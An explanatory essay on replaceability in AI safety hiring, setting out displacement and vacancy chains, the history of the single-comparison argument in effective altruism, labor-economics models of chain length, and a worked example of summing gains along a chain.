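# Vacancy chains and displacement chains when AI safety organizations hire

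## What changes when someone takes an AI safety job

When an organization fills a competitive job, the people it turns down go and do something else. Anyone estimating how much good the hire did has to decide how many of these people to count. This problem is called replaceability, mostly within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. It comes up often in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, because someone who fails to get one job there usually wants another in the same field.

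Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has money for one more researcher. That makes one post (a job at one employer, which one person can hold at a time). Either of the two finalists, Ruth and Karl, would do well. The nonprofit picks Ruth by a small margin, and a few months later Karl takes a job with a university research group. Ruth's acceptance doesn't change very much at the nonprofit, since Karl would have done nearly the same work. But Karl now holds a university post that somebody else might have had, and nobody at the nonprofit knows where that person went. If Ruth came from another safety organization, she also left a vacant post there.

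AI safety employers include AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which have their own safety teams, and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also hire, as do academic groups, often a professor with a handful of researchers. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. He put the 2022 total at 400.

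McAleese reached his total by listing organizations, visiting their websites and guessing how many people at each one work on safety, so it counts only people at places he recognized as safety organizations. One reader, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that maybe a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count. Another, an academic, thought the bigger error was the missing people, because plenty of researchers do safety work without calling it that, and McAleese agreed that he had left such people out. The number has presumably grown since, as technical staff had been increasing by about 21 percent a year. Still, the field's rough scale is clear enough, at over a thousand people and about a hundred employers. More than half of the technical organizations on the list have five people or fewer. In a field that small, the runner-up for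 one job is quite likely to be a finalist for the next.

Karl is quite likely to get a safety job, but he may not find one even if he is good. MATS Research, which runs a training program for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. A common complaint was that organizations lack senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hire very selectively even when they have the money.

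### The surgeon and the next-best candidate

The standard illustration comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a July 2015 post by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned down her job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved patients too, so her taking the job likely saved fewer than 100 additional people.

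The 100 lives the surgeon saves are her direct impact, meaning the good a person does in a post, ignoring what would have happened without them. The next-best candidate is the person the hospital would have hired had she not applied. The single comparison is her direct impact minus what the next-best candidate would have achieved in the same post. It leaves out what the candidate who isn't hired does instead. The result can be close to zero, or even negative if the hospital misjudged the two and hired the worse surgeon.

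The single comparison is meant to estimate net impact, which Todd calls "true" or "counterfactual" impact. This is the difference between the world in which she takes the post and the world in which she doesn't, counting everyone affected. The estimate is wrong if the next-best candidate has something else worth doing, because the comparison includes what he would do at her hospital but leaves out what he does when she is hired instead. Perhaps he goes to a hospital across town that could find nobody else, and some patients there survive partly because she got the first job. Or he takes the post across town ahead of a third surgeon, and what the third surgeon does instead has to be counted too. If he gives up medicine and does little of value afterwards, the single comparison is about right.

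For Ruth and Karl, the single comparison gives a small number because the finalists were closely matched. This will often happen when a selective employer chooses between good candidates, so the argument is discouraging for the applicants such employers want.

### Where the single comparison came from

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, made this argument in 2006, before 80,000 Hours existed, in *Why activists should consider making lots of money*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. In his example, Alice and ten other people apply to coordinate campaigns for an advocacy group. Alice gets the job and feels good about her work, but forgets that one of the others would have done "all sorts of great work too". If nonprofits have fixed budgets and fill nearly all their posts, Alice adds only as much as she outperforms the person the group would have hired instead. Tomasik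 used this to argue for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Few people donate on that scale, so if Alice doesn't make those donations, probably nobody will. According to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* entry, his essay was the first explicit statement of the case for earning to give.

In the revised version of the essay, Tomasik adds that this "will usually not be quite true". Suppose that all the nonprofits in a sector rank applicants in the same order and have a fixed number of posts between them. If Alice joins the pool and gets a post, another nonprofit hires the runner-up, and the lowest-ranked person who would otherwise have had a post anywhere in the sector is squeezed out. Alice should therefore be compared with that person, who may be much weaker than the runner-up. Tomasik acknowledges that this assumes the person squeezed out goes on to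 do work of no net value. He also expects the true difference Alice makes to be somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, since real employers don't always squeeze out the weakest person and a very able hire may cost more. Tomasik (2014), in *Making Money Making Change*, later appended a comment to an older piece of his, saying that he was no longer sure jobs were as replaceable as he had suggested.

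In 2012, 80,000 Hours took up the argument in *The Road Less Travelled*, which advised that conventional ethical careers often aren't the way to have the most impact, and that people should look for work that nobody else would do. A month later, its post *The replaceability effect* considered someone who wants to become an investment banker and give half the money away. Even if banking is harmful, the post argues, this person adds little harm because another banker would have done the same job, and that banker would have donated far less. The post acknowledges that the other banker then "pushes someone else out of a job", and so on down the line, but concludes that in such a competitive industry "all of the effects here are pretty small".

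That may well be right for banking, where the top applicants resemble one another and few would have donated much whatever job they took. But in a chain of AI safety researchers, each person may care about the same problem as the one who displaced them, and may keep working on it.

Todd (2012), in his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the single comparison the "Simple Analysis" and criticized it for missing the "Iteration Effect". The replacement would have had a job too, someone else fills that one, and a chain of replacements follows. His "Sophisticated Analysis" includes each step. Todd helped popularize the idea, and he made this objection in the same year as the posts that left it out.

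William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, brought the simple version into academic ethics. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines a graduate, Sophie, who can either work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world or take a lucrative job and give away two-thirds of her income. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her working there saves one extra life a week. In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that the replacement issue "can be considerably more complex" but sets the complications aside because, he says, they don't affect the basic philosophical point.

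That is mostly fair for MacAskill's purpose, because he needs replaceability only to show that direct impact overstates the difference Sophie makes. He has three other arguments for her donating (she could pay for more than one charity worker, choose the best charity, and switch causes later). But the figure of one life a week depends on what the other doctor does instead. If he goes on to save nearly as many people at a second charity whose post would otherwise have stayed empty, Sophie does far more good by taking the charity job than the footnote implies.

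In the July 2014 80,000 Hours article *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan reports that MacAskill distinguished the "simple view", "simplistic replaceability" and "correct replaceability". O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains only correct replaceability, the more complex idea. It takes into account everything that would have gone differently in the job itself and "in any other jobs affected by the employment decision", whether through knock-on effects or through the labor market. Presumably, the simple view credits people with their whole direct impact, and simplistic replaceability is the single comparison.

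Correct replaceability is net impact applied to jobs, and it was still hard to measure. MacAskill and Todd asked O'Keeffe-O'Donovan the narrower question of how many extra jobs of a given type are created when one more person joins the pool of workers. Paul Christiano had already tried to model the problem, and Todd thought his analysis was the best available.

### The 2015 retraction

By then the simple version of the replaceability argument had critics. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn objected that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so taking a job there displaces nobody, and that outsiders can rarely tell what an employer would otherwise have done because hiring is so opaque. His main target was the use of replaceability to excuse work in harmful industries. Todd replied in the comments that people did often misuse the argument this way, but that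 80,000 Hours had never said a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero.

In the July 2015 post, Todd more or less took that back. He wrote that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability", suggesting that people could just compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and that their direct impact was typically close to zero. It had used this as a partial defense of taking potentially harmful jobs. He was concerned that some people had been too discouraged to take jobs at high-impact organizations, including 80,000 Hours, and he apologized. He explained that most people were thinking about their impact in the wrong way and that the right way was hard to explain in full, so the organization had used a version that was conceptually stronger but sometimes misleading. Looking back, he thought it might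 have been better not to draw attention to the idea.

Todd retracted less than his apology might suggest. He still thought the surgeon argument was a good one and that true impact is less than direct impact, and he kept the argument as a relatively weak reason for earning to give. He no longer concluded that true impact is hardly anything, because if it is half of a large direct impact, it is still large.

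Todd also listed reasons why the shortfall might be modest. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one, as employers who complain about hiring tend to imply. And the person who would have taken the job is free to work for another worthwhile organization, so "there are complicated ripple effects". Todd recommends that applicants ask the employer what it would do without them, which can tell them something about the salary and the gap between candidates. Employers can't say much about the ripple effects, though. Ruth's nonprofit may have heard where Karl went, but it doesn't know who lost out to him.

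Todd wrote that he would still like to explain how to analyze replaceability in typical decisions. In 2021 he added a reference to an interview and a reading list. The 80,000 Hours archive on the topic has nine items, the latest a November 2020 podcast with Todd. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the definition of replaceability is still based on a single comparison, namely how much a role's impact would vary with the "next most likely candidate" in it.

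Comparing only Ruth with Karl may do less harm than it seems. Suppose Karl takes the university job from a third researcher, who takes another job from a fourth. *Replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain. Suppose also that Ruth's old employer starts a vacancy chain by hiring someone to replace her. All these moves together might add so little that comparing Ruth with Karl was good enough. Or the largest effect of hiring Ruth might be that someone several moves away enters or leaves the field. It is still an open question whether these further moves change the result of the comparison, and by how much.

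## Two kinds of chain and how long they run

Both chains begin when Ruth signs her contract. In Karl's chain, people end up with jobs they wanted less. Karl would rather have had the nonprofit post, and the researcher he beat at the university would probably rather have had the job Karl got. At Ruth's old employer, people move into jobs they like more. Someone leaves a job to take over hers, and that person's old job goes to somebody who prefers it to what they had before.

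A displacement chain begins when an extra person takes a post. Whoever would otherwise have had that post takes one that someone else would have had, and so on. A vacancy chain begins when a post opens. Whoever fills it leaves another post open, which someone else then fills, and so on. Each changed placement in either kind of chain is a link.

| | Displacement chain | Vacancy chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
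| What starts it | An extra person who needs a post | An extra post that needs a person |
| Which way people move | Down their own list of preferred jobs | Up their own list of preferred jobs |
| What ends it | A displaced person leaves the field, or takes a post that would have stayed empty | An employer hires from outside the field, leaves the post empty or abolishes it |
| Who usually sets it off | A worker who enters the field | An employer who creates a post, or a worker who leaves the field |

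Vacancy chains are easier to observe than displacement chains because they consist of moves that people actually make. A researcher with good personnel records can follow an opening from one employer to the next. Karl never held the nonprofit post, so personnel records don't show that he missed out on it. Each link in his displacement chain is a difference between what happened and what would have happened if Ruth hadn't taken the job. The nonprofit can guess at the first difference because it ranked its finalists, but each later employer knows only whom it turned down itself.

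### Four cases

When a newcomer fresh from a training program wins an existing post at an AI company, the field has as many posts as before and one more person who wants them, so a displacement chain begins. If the post was open because its last holder left for a rival, a vacancy chain was already running, and the newcomer has ended it. Had the company instead hired the runner-up from a nonprofit, she would have left a post there, someone else would have moved into it, and so on. The displacement chain consists of these lost moves, which the vacancy chain would otherwise have produced. The same thing happens in the wider economy. *Job Vacancy Chains in Metropolitan Labor Markets* (Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson, 2002) notes in its review of earlier work that when more openings go to unemployed people, who leave no job behind, people who already have jobs get fewer chances to move.

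When an employer creates a post and hires someone from a rival to fill it, a vacancy chain starts. The rival then has an opening, and whoever fills it may leave another opening elsewhere. The finalists who miss out are no worse off than if the employer had never created the post.

The analysis changes if the question is about Ruth's decision rather than the employer's. The nonprofit has its money either way, and if Ruth says no, Karl gets the post and she stays where she is. If she says yes, she displaces Karl and opens up her old post, without adding a person or a post to the field. Karl might apply for the job she left. If he gets it, each has the job the other would have had if Ruth had said no, and both chains stop there.

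A researcher who retires doesn't create a post, but she leaves one without a holder, and her employer looks for someone just as it would for a new post. So this is a vacancy chain too, although a worker set it off. When an employer abolishes a post, the holder has to look for another one and may beat somebody who would otherwise have got it. That is a displacement chain, even though nobody has entered the field. (If the post was already empty, nobody loses a job, and the employer has merely ended a vacancy chain.)

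So losing a worker has the same kind of effect as adding a post, and losing a post has the same kind of effect as adding a worker. *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor Markets* (Blum, Roth and Rothblum, 1997) models this mathematically. In the model, each employer has one post at a fixed salary, and employers and workers rank each other. The market starts out stable, meaning that no employer and worker would both prefer each other to what they have now. Then someone retires, or a new employer arrives with an empty post.

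An employer with an empty post offers it to the worker it likes best. If she prefers her present job, the employer tries the next name on its list. If she accepts, her old employer has an empty post and does the same. This continues until no employer with an opening can attract anyone it wants, and the market is then stable again. Blum and colleagues prove that the order in which employers make their offers doesn't affect who ends up where. The outcome is also the same whether employers fill openings one by one or wait until several have piled up.

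They also prove that no remaining worker ends up worse off and no original employer ends up better off. Every result in the model has a counterpart for when workers enter or employers remove posts. In that case, no existing worker can gain and no remaining employer can lose.

"Better off" here refers to each side's own ranking. An AI safety group may be pleased to hire a researcher who would have done more good elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The result about the order of offers also depends on strict rankings and on the process running to completion. If the hiring season closes after a single offer, the outcome depends on which employer made it. Candidates with rent to pay often accept the offer they have, so timing probably matters in practice.

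A chain can also close on itself, as when Karl takes Ruth's old job. Bonifacio, Guiñazú and colleagues (2024), in *Counting steps for re-stabilization in a labor matching market*, use a similar model to study a worker who resigns with nothing lined up, hoping for a better job. In their example with four workers and four firms, worker 1 quits firm 2, which hires worker 4 away from firm 4. Firm 4 then hires worker 3 away from firm 3, and firm 3 hires worker 1. The chain has three links and ends with the person who started it, without anyone entering or leaving the market. All three workers prefer their new jobs, and all three firms end up with someone they rank lower than the person they lost. In the model, the worker who resigns always gets a better offer eventually, provided that some other stable arrangement would have given them a better job, which real workers can't check before they resign.

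### Following an opening from church to church

The standard way to estimate the length of a vacancy chain comes from the sociologist Harrison White, who coined the term. White studied Methodist, Presbyterian and Episcopal clergy in the 1960s and published his theory as *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). He followed the openings instead of the clergy. A chain begins when a pastor dies, retires or changes careers, or when a new church opens. If the pastor of church B then takes over church A, the opening moves from A to B. It keeps moving until a church hires someone who has no church of his own, or leaves the post empty.

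White sorted the churches into strata, such as large, medium and small. For each stratum, he estimated the probability that an opening there would move to each of the other strata or leave the system. The theory assumes that these probabilities are fixed and depend only on where the opening is now. The same probabilities therefore apply to an opening at a large church whether its pastor died or left to replace a pastor who died.

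In a made-up example, large churches fill 50 percent of their openings with pastors from other large churches and 30 percent with pastors from small ones, and the other 20 percent leave the system. Small churches fill 40 percent of their openings with pastors from other small churches, and the other 60 percent leave the system. A chain that starts at a small church includes that opening, a 40 percent chance of a second, a 16 percent chance of a third, and so on, so its expected length is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 openings. The expected length L of a chain that starts at a large church satisfies L = 1 + 0.5L + 0.3 × 1.67, so L is 3.

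With more strata it is easier to use matrices. Let Q be the table of probabilities, with a row for the stratum where an opening is now and a column for the stratum it moves to:

| Opening is now at | Moves to a large church | Moves to a small church |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large church | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Small church | 0 | 0.4 |

Q gives the expected openings after one move, Q² after two moves, and so on. The identity matrix I stands for the opening that started the chain. The sum I + Q + Q² + … equals (I − Q)⁻¹, which in this example is:

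| Chain starts at | Expected openings at large churches | Expected openings at small churches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large church | 2 | 1 |
| Small church | 0 | 1.67 |

The expected length of a chain is the sum of its row, which is again 3 for large churches and 1.67 for small ones. Some authors write Q with columns, instead of rows, for the place where the opening is now, and the lengths are then the column sums.

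White found longer chains when the pastor of a large church retired. According to Blum and colleagues, this was because large churches often hired the pastors of other large or medium-sized churches, while small churches often promoted an assistant pastor, which left no other church without a pastor. Later researchers found the same pattern among American college football coaches. The longest chains started at the most prestigious teams, which were most likely to hire someone who was already a head coach.

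The sociologist Ivan Chase reviews typical chain lengths in Scientific American's *Hermit Crabs Trade Up by Exchanging Shells in Queue*. In White's studies of clergy and later studies of other occupations, about 2.5 to 3.5 people moved per chain. Housing chains are about as long. In Manhattan, Frank Kristof found that about 2.4 families moved to better apartments for each new apartment built, and a later study of the whole US housing market found about 3.5. Chase dropped empty shells into a tide pool on Long Island and found that an average of 2.5 hermit crabs per chain moved to a new shell.

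Simple arithmetic may explain why chains average around three in such different systems, though Chase guesses that the demography of humans and hermit crabs may have something in common. If p is the chance that one opening leads to another, the expected length is 1/(1 − p). A length of 2.5 means that p is 0.6, and a length of 3.5 means that it is about 0.71. So the systems only need to have in common that about 60% to 71% of openings go to someone who leaves another opening behind. For chains to average ten, p would have to be 0.9, and not many employers recruit so little from outside.

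These lengths also give a rough idea of how many people a newcomer displaces. If a newcomer takes an opening that would normally have led to three moves, three people miss a move they would otherwise have made. The last of them would often have been a newcomer too.

White's theory applies only to posts that are scarce, held by one person at a time, closed to newcomers until they are empty, and left behind when the holder moves. Most jobs at AI safety organizations fit this description. A personal research grant may not, because a researcher who gives one up to take a job elsewhere leaves no post for anyone to fill. The funder may give the money to someone else or spend it on something different.

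White's approach also leaves out people and includes only openings and probabilities. Blum and colleagues attribute the randomness to preferences the sociologist can't see, which is a reason to be careful about using an average length to predict a particular chain. Even theorists who include preferences have found length hard to predict. In *Vacancy chain length in a matching model*, Ando and Kitahara (2026) show that chains are not necessarily shorter when workers start in an arrangement they like better, although one might expect fewer of them to move when a post opens. Chains are shorter if no firm prefers an outsider to a worker it has gained in the better arrangement.

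### What a new job is worth to everyone who moves

Most of this research only counts moves. Persky and colleagues wanted to know how much better off a new job makes people, because American cities pay companies to create jobs and often count the whole payroll as a benefit. Some economists object that many of those hired would have had decent jobs anyway.

In the simplest version of their model, all the jobs in a city sit on a single ladder. An opening can go to someone on the rung just below, with probability p. It can also go to someone from outside the ladder, such as an unemployed person or a migrant from another city, or the employer can drop the job. A new job always finds someone, so it counts as one filled opening. It leads to a second filled opening with probability p, to a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of filled openings is

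m = 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

Chain length depends only on p, so it doesn't matter whether chains end sooner because outsiders take more of the jobs or because employers drop more of them.

For the gains, let w be the wage of the new job, and let d be the wage a person gives up as a fraction of the wage they get. If d is 0.8, someone who takes a $100,000 job gives up $80,000 and gains $20,000, or (1 − d)w. Persky and colleagues assume that outsiders also give up a fraction d. The second opening in the chain pays only dw and occurs only with probability p, so its expected gain is dp times the first. The third is smaller again by the same factor. The total expected gain, V, is

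V = (1 − d)w × [1 + dp + (dp)² + …] = w(1 − d)/(1 − dp).

V is larger than the first mover's gain, (1 − d)w, if p is above zero, because other people may then also move up. V is smaller than the wage if p is below one, because 1 − d is then smaller than 1 − dp.

A single chain shows why V is less than the wage. Ann leaves an $80,000 job for the new $100,000 one and gains $20,000. Bo leaves a $64,000 job for Ann's old one and gains $16,000. Cy moves from another city, where he could have earned $51,200, to take Bo's old job, and gains $12,800. Together they gain $48,800, which is the new wage minus the $51,200 Cy gave up. The wages in the middle cancel out because each person after Ann gets the wage the previous one gave up. The total would equal the whole wage only if the last person in the chain gave up nothing.

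Before looking at data, Persky and colleagues guessed that p was about 0.65 and d was between 0.8 and 0.9. These values imply chains of about three filled openings and a total gain of roughly 20 to 40 percent of the new wage.

Persky and colleagues then estimated a version with five pay groups, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. From 1987 to 1993, about 600 household heads and spouses in the survey took new positions each year. For each pay group, they calculated what share of the people who took jobs there came from each of the other groups, from unemployment, from outside the labor force and from elsewhere in the country. This is the matrix Q with columns for the openings, so the chain lengths are column sums.

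| Hourly pay of the new job (1992 prices) | Filled openings per new job | Total gain as a share of the new wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25.50 to $40.00 | 3.48 | 43% |
| $16.40 to $25.50 | 3.48 | 42% |
| $10.50 to $16.40 | 2.73 | 56% |
| $6.70 to $10.50 | 2.28 | 62% |
| $4.25 to $6.70 | 1.53 | 69% |

The best-paid jobs start the longest chains because 73 percent of them go to people who already have jobs in the area, compared with about 35 percent of the worst-paid jobs. But the gains are a larger share of the wage at the bottom, where chains are short, because people who take badly paid jobs without leaving another job in the area tend to have poor alternatives. Persky and colleagues assumed that unemployed people, migrants and people entering the labor force give up alternatives worth 75 percent of the wage when they take a job in one of the top two wage groups, but only 31 percent in the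 bottom group.

Those percentages are partly guesswork, and the results depend on them. When Persky and colleagues assumed instead that everyone from outside gives up 25 percent of the wage, the total gain was between 72 and 75 percent in all five groups. So chains of 3.5 and 1.5 openings produced nearly the same gain per dollar of wages. The gain depended more on what the people entering from outside would otherwise have been doing than on how many others changed jobs along the chain.

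There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact lengths. Persky and colleagues constructed their chains from unrelated job changes instead of following real ones. They assumed, as White did, that the next link depends only on the level of the current opening. About half of the people in the sample had changed positions without changing employers, so the chains include promotions, and a chain of 3.5 openings affects fewer than 3.5 employers. The gains also include only those to workers, not whatever employers and the public get from having one person in a job rather than another, which is most of what matters for an AI safety post.

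People who moved down the ladder took between 4 and 11 percent of the jobs in every group but the highest, and Persky and colleagues also had to decide how to count them. Suppose an engineer loses a senior job and takes a mid-level one that a city has paid to create. Her senior job may now be open, but it would have been open anyway, so it doesn't belong to the chain. Without the new job, she would probably have taken a similar one from somebody else. Persky and colleagues therefore spread these people across the other categories, so that in the model a new job never causes an opening further up the ladder. Similarly, if Ruth was about to leave her old post anyway, the nonprofit's offer didn't open it.

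### How often employers refill a post

A vacancy chain can continue only if employers replace the people they lose. Many American workplaces seem to have a fixed number of posts. In *Vacancy Chains*, Elsby, Michaels and colleagues (2022) looked at government records for millions of workplaces and found that about 55 percent had exactly the same number of employees from one quarter to the next, and 35 percent had the same number after two years. Workplaces that stayed the same size were still replacing people who left. In a smaller survey that also counts hires and departures, those that were the same size two years apart had hired the equivalent of 35 percent of their staff in the meantime.

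From that survey, Elsby and colleagues calculate that about 45 percent of US hiring between 2000 and 2016 replaced people who had quit. For each workplace and quarter, they count replacement hires as the smaller of two numbers, quits and hires. If seven people quit and the workplace hires five, all five are replacement hires. The share was close to 48 percent in 2007 and fell to about 35 percent in the recession that followed. It is 7.5 percent if they count only hires at workplaces whose size didn't change, and nearly 40 percent if they allow the size to change by two workers or 2 percent.

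*Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2020) reports that 56 percent of vacancies in Germany are for old jobs that someone has quit. The figure comes from an annual survey that asked employers at 7,500 to 15,000 workplaces why the last opening they had filled arose, according to the working paper (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019). Between 2000 and 2015, 47 percent of these openings were permanent replacements and 9 percent were temporary ones, for instance to cover maternity leave. About 35 percent were new permanent jobs.

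The 45 percent and the 56 percent come from different countries and also measure different things. Elsby and colleagues count hires and infer the reason from the totals. If an accountant quits and the same workplace hires a programmer, they record a replacement, though the programmer may be in an entirely new post. The German employers would presumably have called the programmer's post a new job. But the German survey covers only one opening per workplace and doesn't cleanly separate people who quit from people who were laid off. The American figure excludes layoffs and also retirements, even though a retirement can start a vacancy chain.

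Schoefer and Mercan also make a rough extrapolation, which they call speculative, to the United States, where people change jobs much more often, and get a replacement share of about 93 percent. This assumes that both countries create new jobs at the same rate. The assumption is probably wrong, because the 45 percent that Elsby and colleagues found is far lower, even allowing for the different definitions. There is better evidence that employers respond to quits by hiring. Among West German workplaces with at least 50 employees, each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1 additional hires in the same year.

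Neither share is the p in 1/(1 − p), though, because p depends on whether the replacement leaves a post that someone else then fills. If an employer replaced everybody who quit but hired only new graduates, every chain would end after one link. In a model by Elsby and colleagues, each new post leads to about two hires on average, and fewer in recessions because more of the openings go to the unemployed. Gianelle and Tattara (2014), in *Vacancy chains and the business cycle*, traced actual chains in the employment records of manufacturing workers in a large Italian region. The chains accounted for more than a third of all hires. They too became longer and more numerous in good times, and they tended to be shorter when they began with a young worker or a small firm.

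In AI safety, p would be the share of openings filled by people who leave another safety post, provided their old employers refill it. McAleese estimates that technical staff grow by about 21 percent a year, so for every 100 researchers, at least 21 people a year have to come from outside, and each of them ends a vacancy chain. If another 20 researchers switch from one safety employer to another in the same year, about half of all hires come from inside and the average chain is about two openings long. If only five switch, the average is about 1.2. Replacing people who leave the field brings in more outsiders, which shortens chains further. Vacancy chains in AI safety are therefore probably shorter on average than White's, unless researchers change employers very often.

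Senior posts may be an exception. The managers whom MATS interviewed were short of people who can supervise others, and most such people presumably already work at another safety organization. A group that loses a senior researcher might therefore hire from a rival, which would then have the same problem. The group could also promote someone and hire at entry level to replace them, an option that Forsythe and Mun's *Vacancy Chains with Endogenous Ports of Entry* adds to the model of Elsby and colleagues. If the entry-level hire were a new graduate, the chain would end after two links, without taking anyone from another employer. If the group found nobody good enough to supervise, it might leave the post empty, and the chain would stop before anyone had moved.

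## Adding up the gains and losses along a displacement chain

In the wage example, Ann, Bo and Cy gained $48,800 between them, and most of their wages canceled out in the addition. Calculating a displacement chain's effect on AI safety takes a similar sum, but of the good people do in each post instead of their pay.

Michael St Jules wrote out this sum in *Replaceability with differing priorities*. He starts with the difference between the newcomer and the next-best candidate in the first post. That candidate takes a second post from somebody else, so St Jules adds the difference between those two people in the second post. He does the same for each later post in the chain.

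The sum must also include the outside value of the last person displaced, which is the good or harm they do without a safety post. It must also account for what the newcomer would otherwise have done with her time. St Jules handles this by calculating the sum for each career the newcomer is considering, always relative to a world in which she does nothing, and then comparing the results.

If the output of a post is its importance times the ability of the person in it, the net impact of a newcomer who starts a chain with n links is

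w₁(a₀ − a₁) + w₂(a₁ − a₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ₋₁ − aₙ) + v − u.

Here a₀ is the newcomer's ability, a₁ is the ability of the first person she displaces, and so on. The weight w₁ is the importance of the first post, and w₂ is the importance of the second. Finally, v is the outside value of the last person displaced, and u is the good the newcomer's alternative would have added.

### Ruth, Karl, Lena and Omar

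Suppose Ruth is new to AI safety and would otherwise have done nothing of much value. Her ability is 100 and Karl's is 95. When the nonprofit hires Ruth, Karl gets the university job ahead of Lena, whose ability is 85. Lena then gets a small think tank's job ahead of Omar, whose ability is 60. Omar leaves the field and also does nothing of much value, so v and u are both zero. The nonprofit job has a weight of 1.0, the university job 0.8 and the think tank job 0.5.

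| Post | Output if Ruth joins | Output if she doesn't | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit (1.0) | Ruth: 100 | Karl: 95 | 5 |
| University (0.8) | Karl: 76 | Lena: 68 | 8 |
| Think tank (0.5) | Lena: 42.5 | Omar: 30 | 12.5 |
| Total | 218.5 | 193 | 25.5 |

Ruth's net impact is 25.5. Her direct impact of 100 is about four times as large, and the single comparison gives 5, about a fifth of the net impact.

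About half of the gain comes from the think tank because Lena is much better than Omar, even though the post is the least important of the three. St Jules guessed that later terms would tend to be smaller, because posts further down the chain are less desirable and so probably less important. That may be true of the posts, but the size of each term also depends on the difference between the people who could fill the post.

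If the four abilities were 100, 75, 65 and 60, the largest gap would be at the top. The gains would be 25, 8 and 2.5, for a total of 35.5, and the single comparison would capture 70 percent of it. So the single comparison misses the largest share of the total gain when the finalists are close, which is also when it most discourages the person who got the job.

Hiring one of two equally good finalists can still make a difference, because the other finalist takes a job elsewhere. Suppose that Karl's ability is also 100. The gain at the nonprofit disappears, but the gain at the university rises from 8 to 12 because Karl is now further ahead of Lena, and the gain at the think tank is still 12.5. Ruth's net impact is 24.5, only 1 less than before. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated how much good a new graduate would do by joining the field, and wrote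 that the contribution is zero if someone equally good would have filled the role. That leaves out gains like those at the university and the think tank.

Hazem assumed that 30 percent of the graduate's work wouldn't have happened otherwise, called this a judgment call, and found no measurements to check it against. Hazem has since acknowledged two errors elsewhere in the post, but left the post unchanged and warned that other numbers are probably wrong too. Ruth's net impact happens to be 25.5 percent of her direct impact, so 30 percent isn't an absurd guess, though the single comparison would give 5 percent.

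As evidence that newcomers aren't fully replaceable, Hazem mentions that applications to the MATS training program grow 1.8-fold each year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. If anything, these figures seem to support the opposite conclusion, because if applicants are multiplying faster than posts, the runner-up for each post is probably getting better.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a chain like Ruth's without the numbers. A software developer takes a job at Charity A, so the runner-up, who is nearly as good, goes to Charity B. The less skilled developer Charity B would have hired goes to Charity C and replaces someone who probably wasn't fully qualified. All three charities end up with a better developer, even though the difference at Charity A is small.

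A commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that if someone else would have done a programmer's job equally well, the programmer has no counterfactual impact unless the job would have gone unfilled or the programmer saves colleagues time that the other candidate wouldn't have. This would be right if every developer in the chain were equally good, or if the runner-up had nowhere useful to go, but it doesn't follow just from the first two developers being equally good.

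Multiplying weight by ability assumes that a person with an ability of 100 gets about 5 percent more done than a person with an ability of 95, which will be badly wrong in some jobs. In the post's example, one fundraiser might bring in $1 million where the next-best candidate would have brought in $800,000. But if both are talking to a donor who is undecided about giving $1 million, a slightly better conversation could be worth the whole million.

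### Valuing the people who are freed up

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives a shorter formula, which puts everything after the first post into a single term. If Amy takes an opportunity that Bob would otherwise have taken, her impact is the value of the opportunity, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of the resources she frees up, here Bob's time.

For Ruth, this is 100 − 95 + 20.5 = 25.5. Karl adds the 20.5 by being available to the university, with 8 gained there and 12.5 at the think tank. Replacing the 20.5 with 76, Karl's direct impact at the university, would be wrong because Lena would have produced 68 of that in his place. It would put Ruth's impact at 81, more than three times the correct figure.

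The mistake is easy to make because 80,000 Hours describes the last term by saying that Bob's next-best opportunity is probably pretty good too, which describes Bob's direct impact. Someone who corrects Amy's impact for replaceability also has to correct Bob's, then the impact of whoever Bob displaces, and so on, which gives the full sum again.

80,000 Hours says that Amy can ignore the last term if Bob doesn't share her aims and would otherwise do something of little value. It also says it leaves the term out when evaluating its own work, to be conservative. It counts people it persuaded to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, but excludes anyone whom another group would have persuaded anyway. It doesn't add the value of whatever the other group did with the time this saved.

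### What Ruth gives up

The gains and losses from Ruth's alternative job have to be added up in the same way. If she was a software engineer who donated part of her salary, charities lose nearly all of that donation when she moves, because the engineer who replaces her probably gives much less. St Jules expects the later terms on this side to be small too, because most people in an ordinary industry don't choose their jobs to do good.

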